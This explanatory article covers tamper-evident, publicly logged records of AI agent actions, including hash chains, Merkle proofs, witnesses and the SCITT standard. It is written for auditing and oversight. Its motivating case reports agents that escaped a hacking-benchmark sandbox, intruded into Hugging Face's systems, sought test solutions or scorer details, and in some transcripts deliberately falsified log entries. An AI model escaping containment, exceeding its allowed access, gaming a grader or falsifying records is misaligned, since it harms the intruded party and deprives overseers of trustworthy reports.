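# Signed transparency records for autonomous AI agent actions

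## Why an agent's own log is weak evidence, and what signing and public logging add

A signed transparency record is a digitally signed statement about one action of an AI agent, entered in an append-only log that outsiders can check. An agent is a software system that uses an AI model to choose actions and carry them out through tools, such as sending payments, changing files or calling other companies' systems. Most agents already leave a log, but the organisation that runs the agent usually keeps that log and can change it. A signed transparency record gives a customer, an auditor or a court evidence they can check without relying solely on that organisation's word. The method comes from software supply chains, where publishers sign and log statements about the packages they ship. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published an architecture for it,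 called SCITT (RFC 9943), in 2026.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, list auditability among ten principles for managing their risks. They write that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent did, both during a run and afterwards. They also find that regulators in several jurisdictions are converging on automatic, tamper-evident logs. But they leave the protection of the log to the deployer, whose own conduct the log describes.

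### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found that AI agents had broken into part of its production systems. They were OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Published accounts differ on the agents' goal. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), whose summary is reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The two accounts are based on different records. Hugging Face had commands and its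 own platform's logs, while Wijk and colleagues, who work for or with the evaluation group METR, read transcripts held by OpenAI that included the models' written reasoning.

Most reports give the figure as about 17,600 actions over five days. Schneier on Security quotes a summary that describes these as the actions Hugging Face was "able to recover", dated from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face's replay page, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613. The five days are calendar days. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later corrected its wording to say that the recovered activity spans about four and a half days, of which about two and a half took place inside its own systems.

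So the number counts only the entries that survived, and the total number of actions is unknown. While removing the intruders, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had taken over as a base, then matched those entries with its own. Eleven days before the detailed write-up, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had described "the full attacker action log", with more than 17,000 events. "Full" may only have meant everything the company had. A reader of the first notice could not have known that, and a plain log file would not have shown how much was missing.

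Any such case involves four roles. The agent acts. The harness is the program that runs the model, calls tools for it and usually writes the log. The operator, here OpenAI, is the organisation that deploys and runs the agent. A relying party is anyone who must later check the record, here Hugging Face, the outside investigators and the law enforcement agencies to which Hugging Face reported the break-in. For a week after the intrusion ended, Hugging Face, the main relying party, did not have the operator's log or even know who the operator was. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that it noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face on 20 July.

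Once the investigators had access, they still depended on the operator at almost every step. OpenAI chose the transcripts. It first provided about 285 that matched signs of the intrusion, and later 1,196, some of them the same, that mentioned a message board the agents had set up. OpenAI attested that nobody had redacted them, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no sign of redaction, but investigators can hardly verify more than that when the operator holds the files and hands them over. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated these and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the run, partly because containers had reset, and some broke off early. The investigators believe they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

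These weaknesses are ordinary in an operator's log and don't suggest bad faith on OpenAI's part. A crash can cut the log short, a retention setting can delete it, and anyone with sufficient access, whether the operator's staff or an intruder, can edit it. A relying party who receives the file months later can't tell from its text whether any of this has happened.

Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face held a smaller body of evidence from the same week, so neither could have altered it. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article, describes how a threat-intelligence monitoring system catalogued 544 objects in two public repositories where the agents had stashed files, and copied 510 of them. The upload times cover only eight hours and 36 minutes of a campaign of about 108 hours. This outside copy existed by luck, whereas signing and public logging are meant to produce one for every action,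 before anyone knows there will be a dispute.

### One payment record, from a hash to a public log

Take an invented case. A bakery rents a bookkeeping agent from a software firm, under a contract that requires the owner's approval for any payment above 1,000 euros. One morning the agent pays a flour supplier 4,800 euros without asking, and the harness writes this line:

```
No. 41 | 2026-09-14 10:32:07 UTC | pay EUR 4,800 to Molen Flour, invoice 2217 | approval: none
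```

The software firm is the operator, and the bakery and its accountant are relying parties. The bank statement shows that the money left the account, but not whether anybody approved the payment. When the bakery complains in November, the operator has a reason to change the log line so that it ends in "approval: owner". If the log is an ordinary text file, the operator can do this with one edit that leaves no trace.

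A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that anyone can compute from a piece of data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any input, whether one line or a whole disk, into 64 hexadecimal characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. If "none" becomes "owner" in record 41, the hash changes completely. Reordering the fields also changes it, so record formats fix one exact way of writing the data down before hashing it. If the bakery received the hash in September, it can detect the November edit without having held the record. A hash stored beside the record in the operator's file gives very little protection, because the operator can replace both.

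A digital signature ties the record to a key. The operator holds a secret private key and publishes a matching public key. The private key produces a signature over the record, and anyone with the public key can check that this key signed exactly these bytes. The signed record is called a signed statement, and the operator is its issuer. An intruder who changes "none" to "owner" but lacks the private key cannot produce a valid signature for the altered record. The bakery cannot invent a damaging record and attribute it to the operator, for the same reason. If the bakery obtained its signed copy in September and the operator shows a different one in November, the bakery can show that the operator's key signed both versions. But the operator can sign an altered record as easily as it signed the original, and if nobody outside kept the original, the change can go undetected. Signatures also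 don't reveal that a whole record has been deleted, because its signature is deleted with it.

A hash chain addresses deletion by making each record depend on its predecessor. Write *r*₄₁ for the content of record 41 and *h*₄₀ for the hash of record 40. The hash of record 41 is then

*h*₄₁ = H(*r*₄₁, *h*₄₀),

where H is the hash function applied to both together. Record 42 includes *h*₄₁, record 43 includes *h*₄₂, and so on to the end of the file. Change record 41 and its hash no longer matches the one inside record 42. Remove it and record 42 points to a predecessor that is not there. Swapping two records breaks the links in the same way. Cutting off the end does not: if the file has 60 records and somebody drops the last ten, the remaining 50 form a perfectly good chain.

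A recent open-source package illustrates how hash chaining works and where it fails. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a small Python program by Brian Kuan that runs inside an agent and writes each tool call, model call, data access or approval as one line of a chained file. According to its own page, *halo-record* takes each record without its own hash, inserts the previous record's hash, puts the result into a standard form and applies SHA-256. The first record has 64 zeros in place of a previous hash. Anyone can repeat the calculation because it uses no secret key. In a demonstration on the same page, users can delete a line from the file and see the deletion flagged in the report.

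The hash chain reveals the deletion because the user stopped after deleting the line. Suppose instead that the bakery's operator removes record 41, renumbers records 42 to 60 as 41 to 59, enters *h*₄₀ as the previous hash in the new record 41, and recomputes the hashes of all 19 renumbered records. An ordinary computer does this in a fraction of a second. If the records are signed, the operator signs those 19 again with its own key. Every link now matches, and a relying party who sees only the finished file will find nothing wrong with it.

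A chain held only by the operator gives no protection against the operator, who can change the records and then recompute the chain. *halo-record* acknowledges that an operator can delete a bad day's records and re-seal the chain, or never write a record at all, but maintains that the chain still proves that nobody edited or reordered the records. This is wrong, because recomputing the chain hides edits and reordering just as well as deletions. A commenter on the forum Hacker News raised the problem of edits when Kuan presented the package there (as brian_kuan, in *Show HN*). Such a chain does protect against disk errors, clumsy edits and people who can change the file but do not bother to rebuild the chain.

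The "10:32:07" in record 41 is also weak evidence, because it comes from the operator's clock and the operator can write any time it likes. A time-stamping authority is an outside body that receives a hash, without seeing the payment, and returns a timestamp token, a signed statement that the hash existed at a certain moment by the authority's own clock. Since the last hash in a chain depends on every record before it, one token each evening covers the whole day. If the bakery has the token for 14 September, the operator cannot rewrite the chain in November and pass it off as the old one, because the new final hash will not match the token and an honest authority will not issue another with a September date. However, an operator that expects trouble can prepare two chains on the same evening, one with "none" and one with "owner", obtain tokens for both, and decide later which to show. The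 token also shows only that the record of the payment existed by that evening, not when the payment happened.

That trick can be detected when someone other than the operator keeps the log. In a full transparency system, the operator sends each signed statement to a transparency service, which checks it against published rules (the registration policy), adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt, a proof signed by the service that the statement is in the log. If the operator registered record 41 in September and deleted it from its own file in November, the bakery can still find the entry in the service's log. If the operator registered two versions, the log contains both, each signed by the operator. However, the operator may never have submitted the record at all. The service might also remove an entry or equivocate, which means showing different versions of the log to different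 people. Merkle trees, which arrange hashes so that short proofs can be made about a long log, help outsiders detect either.

Kuan proposes a lighter remedy, in which an outside party periodically stores the number of records so far and the latest hash. *halo-record* calls this party a witness, a looser use of the word than in transparency logs, where a witness also checks and countersigns successive states of the log. If the witness stored "60 records" and *h*₆₀ at noon on 14 September, a rebuilt chain with only 59 records at that time will not match. The bakery then knows that something has changed, but not what, because the witness never held the records' contents. With one checkpoint a day, the operator has until the next checkpoint to rewrite records made since the last one.

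A witness that the operator runs adds nothing for the customer, as Help Net Security points out. The operator may also stop sending checkpoints. In the forum thread, brian_kuan replied that a missed checkpoint is itself visible, which is true if the customer has agreed a schedule in advance and somebody is watching it. Another commenter thought the main difficulty was that no well-known organisation hosts a witness, and Kuan agreed that the job needs someone outside the vendor.

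### Four questions about a record

Vendors of these tools tend to treat several claims as one. For example, OPAQUE developed TRACE, an open specification for hardware-backed agent records, and Infosecurity Magazine quotes the company's head as saying that general adoption of TRACE would let people "prove what they [the agents] actually did". It is better for a relying party to ask four separate questions, because each requires different evidence.

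The signature identifies the key used to sign the record, but the bakery still needs a reason to believe that the key belongs to the software firm and that nobody had stolen it.

A hash, a token or a log entry shows whether the record has changed since a given time if a party other than the operator has held it since then. It covers only the period after that party received it. The operator could have written anything between 10:32 and registration.

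An outside count can show that a log entry has disappeared, but not that the harness failed to write one or that the agent acted by a route the harness did not capture. In the interview with Help Net Security, Kuan offers the partly recovered Hugging Face logs as an argument for records like these. The argument holds for only part of the case. With a chained log in OpenAI's harness and a count held outside, Wijk and colleagues could have measured how many logged entries their transcripts lacked instead of estimating it. But Hugging Face could not have asked for the chain in the first days, because it did not know whose agents it was fighting.

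A signed and publicly logged record can still be false. The bakery's operator could have set up its harness to write "approval: owner" on every payment from the start. It would then sign the line, chain it, have it time-stamped and register it, and every check described above would succeed. The agent can also falsify entries itself. Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 7% of the transcripts they reviewed contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, though as far as they could find, these were in small and obvious experiments. If OpenAI had signed and publicly logged every entry in those transcripts as soon as its harness wrote it, the false entries would have verified as well as the rest.

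## How an append-only log proves what it contains

If the software firm registered record 41 with a transparency service, the bakery could check the log by downloading every entry, recomputing every hash and looking for its own payment. That works for a thousand entries, but a service with many customers may hold a billion. Transparency logs avoid the download by using a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose top value, the root, commits to every entry below it. The service signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. It can then prove that the log contains an entry by sending a few hashes.

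The best-known logs of this kind belong to Certificate Transparency. When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate from a certification authority (CA), an organisation that vouches for the site's key. A careless or compromised CA can issue a certificate for a site to the wrong person. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where the site's owner can notice a false one. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies the tree and its proofs. It also notes that the mechanism could log any kind of data, and SCITT generalises it.

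### A tree of eight entries

Take a log with eight entries, *d*₀ to *d*₇, in which record 41 with the operator's signature is the last, *d*₇. The service first hashes each entry with a zero byte in front of it:

*L*₀ = H(0x00 ‖ *d*₀), *L*₁ = H(0x00 ‖ *d*₁), and so on to *L*₇ = H(0x00 ‖ *d*₇).

The sign ‖ means that the two pieces are joined end to end, and 0x00 is a byte with the value zero. The results are the leaf hashes. The service then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, puts a byte with the value one in front, and hashes again:

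*N*₀₁ = H(0x01 ‖ *L*₀ ‖ *L*₁), and likewise *N*₂₃, *N*₄₅ and *N*₆₇.

The log then hashes the four results in pairs the same way, so *N*₀₃ = H(0x01 ‖ *N*₀₁ ‖ *N*₂₃) covers entries 0 to 3 and *N*₄₇ covers entries 4 to 7. Hashing those two together gives the root, *R*₈ = H(0x01 ‖ *N*₀₃ ‖ *N*₄₇).

```
                       R8
               /                \
            N03                  N47
          /     \              /     \
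       N01       N23        N45       N67
      /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
     L0   L1   L2   L3    L4   L5   L6   L7
```

The prefixes distinguish entries from inner nodes. Without them, anyone could pass off the 64 bytes *L*₆ ‖ *L*₇ as a log entry, because hashing those bytes would give *N*₆₇. A log of four such fake entries would have the same root as the real log of eight.

Now the bakery wants to know whether record 41 is in the log. It has the record itself and the service's signed root for size 8. The service sends the index, 7, and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes the bakery can't compute for itself: *L*₆, *N*₄₅ and *N*₀₃. The bakery works its way up:

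1. *L*₇ = H(0x00 ‖ *d*₇)
2. *N*₆₇ = H(0x01 ‖ *L*₆ ‖ *L*₇)
3. *N*₄₇ = H(0x01 ‖ *N*₄₅ ‖ *N*₆₇)
4. *R*₈ = H(0x01 ‖ *N*₀₃ ‖ *N*₄₇)

If the last value equals the signed root, record 41 is in the tree at position 7. If the bakery had started from a record ending in "approval: owner", *L*₇ and every value above it would have been different. To make the altered record produce the signed root, the service would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

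The index also determines the order in which the hashes are joined. Reading the index in binary from right to left, the verifier puts the supplied hash on the left for each 1 and on the right for each 0. Entry 7 is 111, so all three supplied hashes go on the left. Entry 5 is 101, so they go left, right, left. This rule works for a full tree like this one. For other sizes, RFC 9162 splits the list at the largest power of two below its length, so seven entries divide into four and three, and the checking procedure accounts for the uneven shape.

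An inclusion proof covers only one entry at one tree size. The bakery cannot use it to learn what else is in the log, including whether the operator later registered a corrected version of record 41.

### Checking that the log has only grown

Suppose the bakery's accountant saved the signed root when the log had four entries. That root, *R*₄, was the hash that now appears inside the larger tree as *N*₀₃. When the log reaches eight entries, the accountant asks for a consistency proof from size 4 to size 8. The service sends a single hash, *N*₄₇, and the accountant computes

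H(0x01 ‖ *R*₄ ‖ *N*₄₇)

and compares the result with the new signed root *R*₈. If they match, the first four entries are the same ones in the same order. If the service had meanwhile removed or altered *d*₂, the left half of its new tree would no longer hash to *R*₄, and the service could find no value to send in place of *N*₄₇ that made the sum come out right.

The proof is this short because four is a power of two, so the whole old tree is a subtree of the new one. To prove consistency between sizes 6 and 8, the service has to send *N*₄₅, *N*₆₇ and *N*₀₃. The accountant uses *N*₀₃ and *N*₄₅ to rebuild the old root, H(0x01 ‖ *N*₀₃ ‖ *N*₄₅), and then all three to build the new one. Because the same hashes are used in both calculations, the old entries must be the same in both trees. Laurie and colleagues give an upper bound of log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up, plus one, for a consistency proof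 in a log of *n* entries.

All of this depends on somebody outside the service having kept an old root. Otherwise, the service can rebuild the tree from the bottom as easily as the bakery's operator rebuilt its hash chain.

### What the proofs cost

Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to an inclusion proof, so a proof for a log of *N* entries needs about log₂ *N* hashes. A proof for a billion entries needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. For the 17,613 recovered actions in the Hugging Face intrusion, a proof would have needed at most 15 hashes, or 480 bytes.

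A plain hash chain is much less efficient. To check that record 41 precedes record 60, a verifier who holds *h*₄₁ and *h*₆₀ needs all 19 records from 42 to 60, because each hash is an input to the next. If there are a million records in between, the verifier needs all of them.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) compares a hash chain with a Merkle tree on a log of 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in the hash chain required sending 40 million hashes on average, about 800 MB. The paper's prototype, which used a Merkle tree, needed about 3 KB. Merkle trees were already old by then, but they had been used mainly for fixed data from a trusted author. Crosby and Wallach assumed that the party keeping the log was untrusted, and found an efficient way to prove that each new root commits to the same earlier events as the root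 before it. Efficient tamper-evident logs build on that result, and RFC 9162 describes its own tree as essentially theirs, with a different treatment of trees that are not full.

A hash chain takes less computation to extend than a hash tree, since a new record needs one hash rather than several. Crosby and Wallach argue that this saving disappears once anyone audits the log, and that a log nobody audits isn't tamper-evident, because a logger that knows nobody will check a root can change the records under it. The tree is still fast enough. Their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when it offloaded the signing.

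They also showed how a log can prove that a filtered list of entries is complete, which most current logs don't do. Each node of the tree can carry a summary of the entries below it, and the hash of the node's parent covers that summary. If the summary is the largest payment in the branch, the bakery can ask for every payment above 1,000 euros and receive them with a proof that none are missing, because the proof shows that every omitted branch has a maximum of 1,000 or less. The operator still has to enter the amounts correctly. With other summaries, the service can delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted no others. RFC 9162 has neither feature, so anyone who wants all the entries about one site or customer has to read the whole log.

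Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, built the Certificate Transparency tree into PunkGo, a program that records what agents do on a person's own computer. At 10,000 entries, its inclusion proofs take 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, as expected for a tree of that size. PunkGo protects the log from the agents, but Zhang acknowledges that someone with administrator access to the machine can edit the stored records and rebuild the tree.

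### A promise to log and a proof of logging

Certificate Transparency's designers didn't want a certificate authority to wait while a log rebuilt its tree. So when a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay. RFC 9162 lets each log set this period. A browser that receives the SCT with a certificate can check the log's signature immediately, but the signature only proves that the log promised to add the certificate.

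For record 41, an SCT would be the service's signed promise, made at 10:32:08, to log the payment by some later time. If the service never logged it, the bakery would have to wait out the merge delay, request an inclusion proof and fail to get one. It would then have signed evidence of a broken promise, but the omission would go unnoticed if nobody requested the proof. A log may also serve a signed root as old as the merge delay, so a false certificate can be in use for up to twice that delay before anyone can find it in the log.

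A browser that requests an inclusion proof from a log reveals which site its user is visiting, so Laurie and colleagues prefer that the website supply the proof. In practice, browsers rely on SCTs. According to the IETF's draft standard *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), browser policies often require two or more SCTs per certificate, so that a dishonest CA can't deceive a browser with the help of just one dishonest log. Chrome's policy still counted SCTs in 2026. In *Change to Chrome's CT policy*, DeBlasio (2026) announced only that SCTs delivered by one little-used route would stop counting from May.

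Newer logs have dropped the promise. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* gives the Go Checksum Database as the better model. Google runs this database to log the hash of every published version of packages in the Go programming language, and the standard download command checks an inclusion proof for each package before accepting it. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* describes a similar choice in a public log for software signatures. Version 2 of that log returns an inclusion proof with each upload, but the uploader has to wait a few seconds while the log gathers entries into batches. That wait matters for an agent that acts every few seconds, and a designer has to decide whether the agent should pause until the proof arrives or continue before its last action is logged. SCITT receipts follow the newer pattern and must support inclusion proofs, while *An Architecture for Trustworthy and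 Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, makes consistency proofs optional.

### Equivocation

An inclusion proof ties an entry to a signed root, but it doesn't guarantee that everybody has the same root. Suppose the software firm signs two versions of record 41, one ending in "none" and one in "owner", and the transparency service colludes with the firm. The service builds two trees that share their first seven entries and differ in the eighth. It gives the bakery a signed root for the tree with "none" and the bakery's insurer a signed root for the tree with "owner".

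Both inclusion proofs succeed. They consist of the same three hashes, *L*₆, *N*₄₅ and *N*₀₃, because the two trees are identical to the left of the last entry. The two checks differ only in the record and the root. The accountant's saved root *R*₄ is also consistent with both trees. This is equivocation, and no calculation by either side can expose it. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this for Certificate Transparency and conclude that, without further mechanisms, users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

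The bakery and the insurer could expose the fraud by comparing roots. Two different roots for size 8, both signed with the service's key, prove misconduct. If the roots are for different sizes, the bakery and the insurer can demand a consistency proof, which the service won't be able to produce. To keep the fraud hidden, the service must always give each reader only roots from the tree that reader has already seen. But comparison works only if the readers know of each other, keep their roots and have a channel the service doesn't control. Crosby and Wallach assume that clients pass each new root to auditors immediately and that at least one auditor is incorruptible. They mention publishing roots in a newspaper as an alternative. RFC 9162 calls the exchange of roots among readers "gossip" and leaves it undefined, as a subject of research. PunkGo doesn't implement it.

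### Monitors

A monitor reads every new entry in a log, checks that the entries produce the signed root, and looks for entries that should not be there. For certificates, the obvious monitor is the site's owner or a company working for that owner. For agent payments, it would be the bakery, since nobody else knows which invoices are real. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people easily forget to check the entries themselves, because there are many libraries for checking the log's own behaviour and a successful check seems sufficient. Those libraries can establish that the service kept its log honestly, but not that an entry is harmless.

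Monitors are in regular use in 2026. Chrome watches the certificate logs it accepts, volunteers run services that alert Go developers to new versions of their packages, and Sigstore has a monitoring tool for its log. The main drawback is that a monitor must download everything, a problem Crosby and Wallach had addressed. Valsorda and others are working on verifiable indexes, which would let a monitor fetch only the entries that concern it, with a proof that none is missing. They expected the indexes to be ready for production before the end of 2026.

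But a monitor must see the same tree as everyone else. In the bakery's case, a dishonest service would show the monitor a harmless tree and show the victim the other one. It could also leave the monitor with an old signed root, so the monitor never sees recent entries. Valsorda's first version of the key directory had this gap and needed a check on the root's age.

### Witnesses

Witnesses are meant to guarantee that everyone sees the same tree. A witness is an independent party that stores the latest root it has seen from a log. When the log produces a new root, it sends the witness that root and a proof that it is consistent with the stored one. If the proof is valid, the witness signs the new root and stores it in place of the old one. The witness never reads the entries and stores only one root per log, however large the log becomes, so witnesses are cheap enough to run as a free public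 service. Relying parties refuse any root that lacks enough of these cosignatures. They can check the cosignatures offline, without contacting the log or each other.

Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* points out that one honest witness is enough to show that a log has only grown. Ruling out a second tree takes more, and the number of required signatures must be chosen carefully. Suppose relying parties accept any 3 of 10 witnesses. A dishonest service can send one tree to witnesses 1 to 3 and another to witnesses 4 to 6. Even if all six are honest, each sees a single growing tree, so both roots collect three cosignatures. Valsorda proposes showing monitors cosignatures from at least 8 of the 10, because any 8 witnesses and any 3 share at least one member, and an honest witness won't have signed two conflicting trees.

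If relying parties require *k* of *n* witnesses and monitors require *m* of *n*, the two sets of witnesses share at least *k* + *m* − *n* members. That number must be larger than the number of witnesses willing to cheat. A log can deceive users even without a colluding quorum of witnesses, although Valsorda writes that they are safe in that case. In the key directory described in Valsorda's article, users accept 2 of 3 witnesses, run by a team at Google, the VPN company Mullvad, and Geomys, Valsorda's own organisation, which also runs the log. If Geomys were dishonest, it could show one tree to Google and another to Mullvad and cosign both, so each tree would have two signatures even if Google and Mullvad were honest. Monitors could block this by requiring all three signatures. For an agent log, it is safer not to count the transparency service's own witness or the operator's.

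Independent witnesses are scarce for another reason. Transparency.dev reports that custodians around the world hold 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small machines built only for witnessing, but that one Google team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them. Fifteen signatures from those devices protect against theft from individual custodians or pressure on them, but offer little more protection than one signature against a mistake or bad faith at TrustFabric.

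For much of 2026, the public witnesses were also not yet in full production. In the spring, Google listed a development witness and a staging witness, and was still preparing one for production. It advised people not to rely on the development witness for any purpose, and that is the one in Valsorda's key directory. IPng Networks offers testing and staging witnesses, with support for the testing one until the end of 2029 (*Certificate Transparency*). Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that its witness runs new code, may well have bugs, and has no one on call when it fails. The Witness Network, a shared project, maintains lists of logs that these witnesses pick up automatically, so a small transparency service can get cosignatures with little effort, but with little guarantee that they will continue.

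Some logging systems include cosigning witnesses from the start, such as the one for signed checksums that Rudberg (2026) describes in *Named policies for Sigsum*. Sigstore planned to add witnesses to version 2 of its log, but has since decided to keep version 1 as the default on its public service for the foreseeable future, partly to spare users two rounds of disruptive changes.

The largest deployment will probably be on the web. Merkle Tree Certificates replace the promise to log a certificate with an inclusion proof, which each site presents to show that its certificate is in a tree whose root the CA has signed. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) states that nobody can issue such a certificate without including it in a public tree. That guarantee depends mostly on requiring outside signatures, because with an inclusion proof alone, a CA could sign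 a private tree and show it to one victim. Clements (2026), in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, writes that Chrome will require at least two signatures on a standalone certificate, one from the CA and one from a recognised mirror, which keeps a copy of the whole log. Because any recognised mirror can provide the second signature, a monitor has to watch them all, and Chrome plans to check both the mirrors and the original logs continuously. Ivezic (2026), in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*, reports that Apple has gone further by requiring three signatures.

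In December 2026 these certificates are still in testing. Help Net Security's *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, is scheduled to issue its first production certificates in the first quarter of 2027. Google plans to admit more CAs from the third quarter. Browser makers can impose such rules because a website whose certificate Chrome rejects loses most of its visitors. Nobody has similar power over agent operators, and the bakery's bank will send 4,800 euros to the flour supplier even if no witness has seen the record.

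## The SCITT standard: from a signed statement to a receipt

The bank will pay with or without a log entry, so a contract or a law has to require logging. Suppose the bakery's next contract requires the software firm to register every payment. The two sides then need a common format, or the accountant's software may be able to read receipts from only one transparency service. Certificate Transparency doesn't provide that format, because its logs accept only certificates. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) extends the same method to any signed statement about an item in a supply chain.

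The project began in 2022 in response to attacks on software supply chains, in which an intruder plants malicious code in a component that many other products use. According to *scitt* (2022), the minutes of the founding session that July, participants discussed a general notary service for claims about artifacts and agreed to start with software while designing for wider use. At the working group's first meeting in November, whose minutes are also titled *scitt* (2022), participants strongly supported adopting an architecture draft, which Birkholz and colleagues developed into the standard. The IETF's steering group approved it in October 2025, and it was published as RFC 9943 in June 2026. Its five authors include Birkholz, of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, and people at Microsoft and Arm. They want to ensure that issuers of important statements can't "hide or shred the evidence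 when it becomes inconvenient later".

Birkholz and colleagues treat Certificate Transparency as a special case of SCITT, in which the certification authority is the issuer, the certificate is its signed statement and the certificate log is the transparency service. They also equate the signed certificate timestamp (SCT) with a transparent statement, SCITT's term for a signed statement with its receipt attached. This is misleading, because an SCT is only a promise to log the certificate, while a SCITT service must log a statement before releasing its receipt.

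All the use cases in RFC 9943 concern software, such as security findings about a product or the assembly of a car's software from many suppliers. The RFC limits its use cases to software for simplicity but allows other uses. During the review of Birkholz and colleagues' draft, Roman Danyliw, a member of the steering group, objected that a sentence about food supply and advanced manufacturing went beyond the working group's charter. The published text mentions both only as possible future uses. Agent records are therefore allowed, but the standard has no fields for them.

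RFC 9943 describes an architecture, and a programmer can't build a complete service from it alone. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (RFC 9942), by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, defines the receipt. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs*, known as SCRAPI, by Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud (2026), defines the web interface. The steering group has approved SCRAPI, but in August 2026 its eleventh revision was still waiting for an editor to prepare it for publication. Its substance is unlikely to change at that stage.

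### From record 41 to a signed statement

A SCITT statement can contain any information about an artifact, which is any physical or non-physical item that moves along a supply chain. The transparency service doesn't have to interpret this information, called the payload. The issuer chooses the payload's format and labels it with its type. Birkholz and colleagues list several formats that software publishers already use, including in-toto, which describes the steps that produced a piece of software, and SLSA, which covers how and where it was built. Neither has a standard field for payment approval, so record 41 needs its own payload format.

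The operator puts the payload into a COSE_Sign1 message. COSE is the IETF's compact binary format for signed messages, and COSE_Sign1 is its version for a single signature. The message contains a protected header, an unprotected header, the payload and a signature that covers the protected header and the payload. Anyone can add to the unprotected header without invalidating the signature, and the receipt will go there later.

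The protected header must name an issuer and a subject. It must also identify the signing key through a certificate, a certificate hash or a key identifier. For record 41, the issuer is the software firm. The issuer chooses the subject, which names what the statement is about, and relying parties can use it to group related statements. If the operator later corrects record 41, the correction should have the same issuer and subject as the original.

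Choosing a subject is easy for a software package. For an agent, the subject could be the payment, the invoice, the agent's run or the agent itself, and the choice affects what the bakery can find. If every payment has its own subject, a search for one subject returns one record and its corrections. If the operator always uses the agent's name as the subject, a search for that name returns everything the operator has logged about the agent. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that relying parties can use the subject to make sure they have a complete set of statements, but in a log built like Certificate Transparency's, they would still have to read every entry to do this.

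Record 41 includes a supplier and a price, which the bakery may not want a logging company to see. Other payloads, such as the full transcript of an agent's run, may be too large to send. The operator can sign a hash of the payload instead. A standard format for this, COSE Hash Envelope (RFC 9995), appeared on 13 July 2026, according to slides from the working group's July meeting (IETF, 2026). The protected header specifies the hash function and can give the type and location of the original. The service can check the signature without seeing the record, and the bakery can still show that its copy matches the hash.

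A hash of such a short record hides little from anyone who can guess its contents. A competitor who knows the format and the supplier could try every plausible amount and invoice number until the hash matched. To prevent this, the operator can add a long random value to the record and share that value only with the bakery. COSE also allows a detached payload, which the parties send separately from the message. This saves space but doesn't hide the payload from the service, which still needs it to check the signature.

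### Registration and the service's own rules

Registering record 41 takes five steps:

1. A client logs in to the transparency service. The client can be the operator or a company acting for it, and SCITT leaves the login method to the service.
2. The service checks the operator's signature and the required header fields. To do this it needs trust anchors, which are the root certificates or other sources of identity that it accepts.
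3. The service applies its registration policy.
4. The service adds the statement to its log, with the unprotected header empty.
5. The service returns a receipt.

Under SCRAPI, the service can send the receipt in its first reply or give the client a web address for collecting it later. With the second method, a registration can fail after the service has accepted the request. The client learns of the failure only if it checks back, so an operator whose agent makes payments all day needs a program to track which records still lack receipts.

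The service decides what to check beyond the signature and the required fields, and Birkholz and colleagues allow a policy that admits every authenticated submission. A stricter service might require numbered payment records, or reject any record without an approval field. If the operator submits only hashes, the service can apply such rules only to information in the header.

SCITT requires the service to register its policies and trust anchors as signed statements in its own log, and to apply the policy it logged most recently. The service can change its policy at any time, but every change leaves an entry. Suppose the service required numbered records in September and dropped the rule for one week in October as a favour to the operator. The accountant could see in the log when the rule was dropped and restored, and would know to check that week's records for gaps. The service must also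 give auditors enough information to repeat the checks on every statement. Auditors can't replay unsigned details of a web request, so Birkholz and colleagues prohibit a service that uses SCRAPI from basing its decisions on them.

A new service has no logged policy to apply to its first entry, so it can begin with a built-in policy, accept a first policy without checks, or receive one through a separate management interface. Birkholz and colleagues prefer that services set the policy entirely through log entries, since auditors can then follow it without special knowledge of the software. SCITT doesn't prescribe a policy format, so an auditor may not be able to use one program to replay the decisions of several services.

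### What the receipt contains

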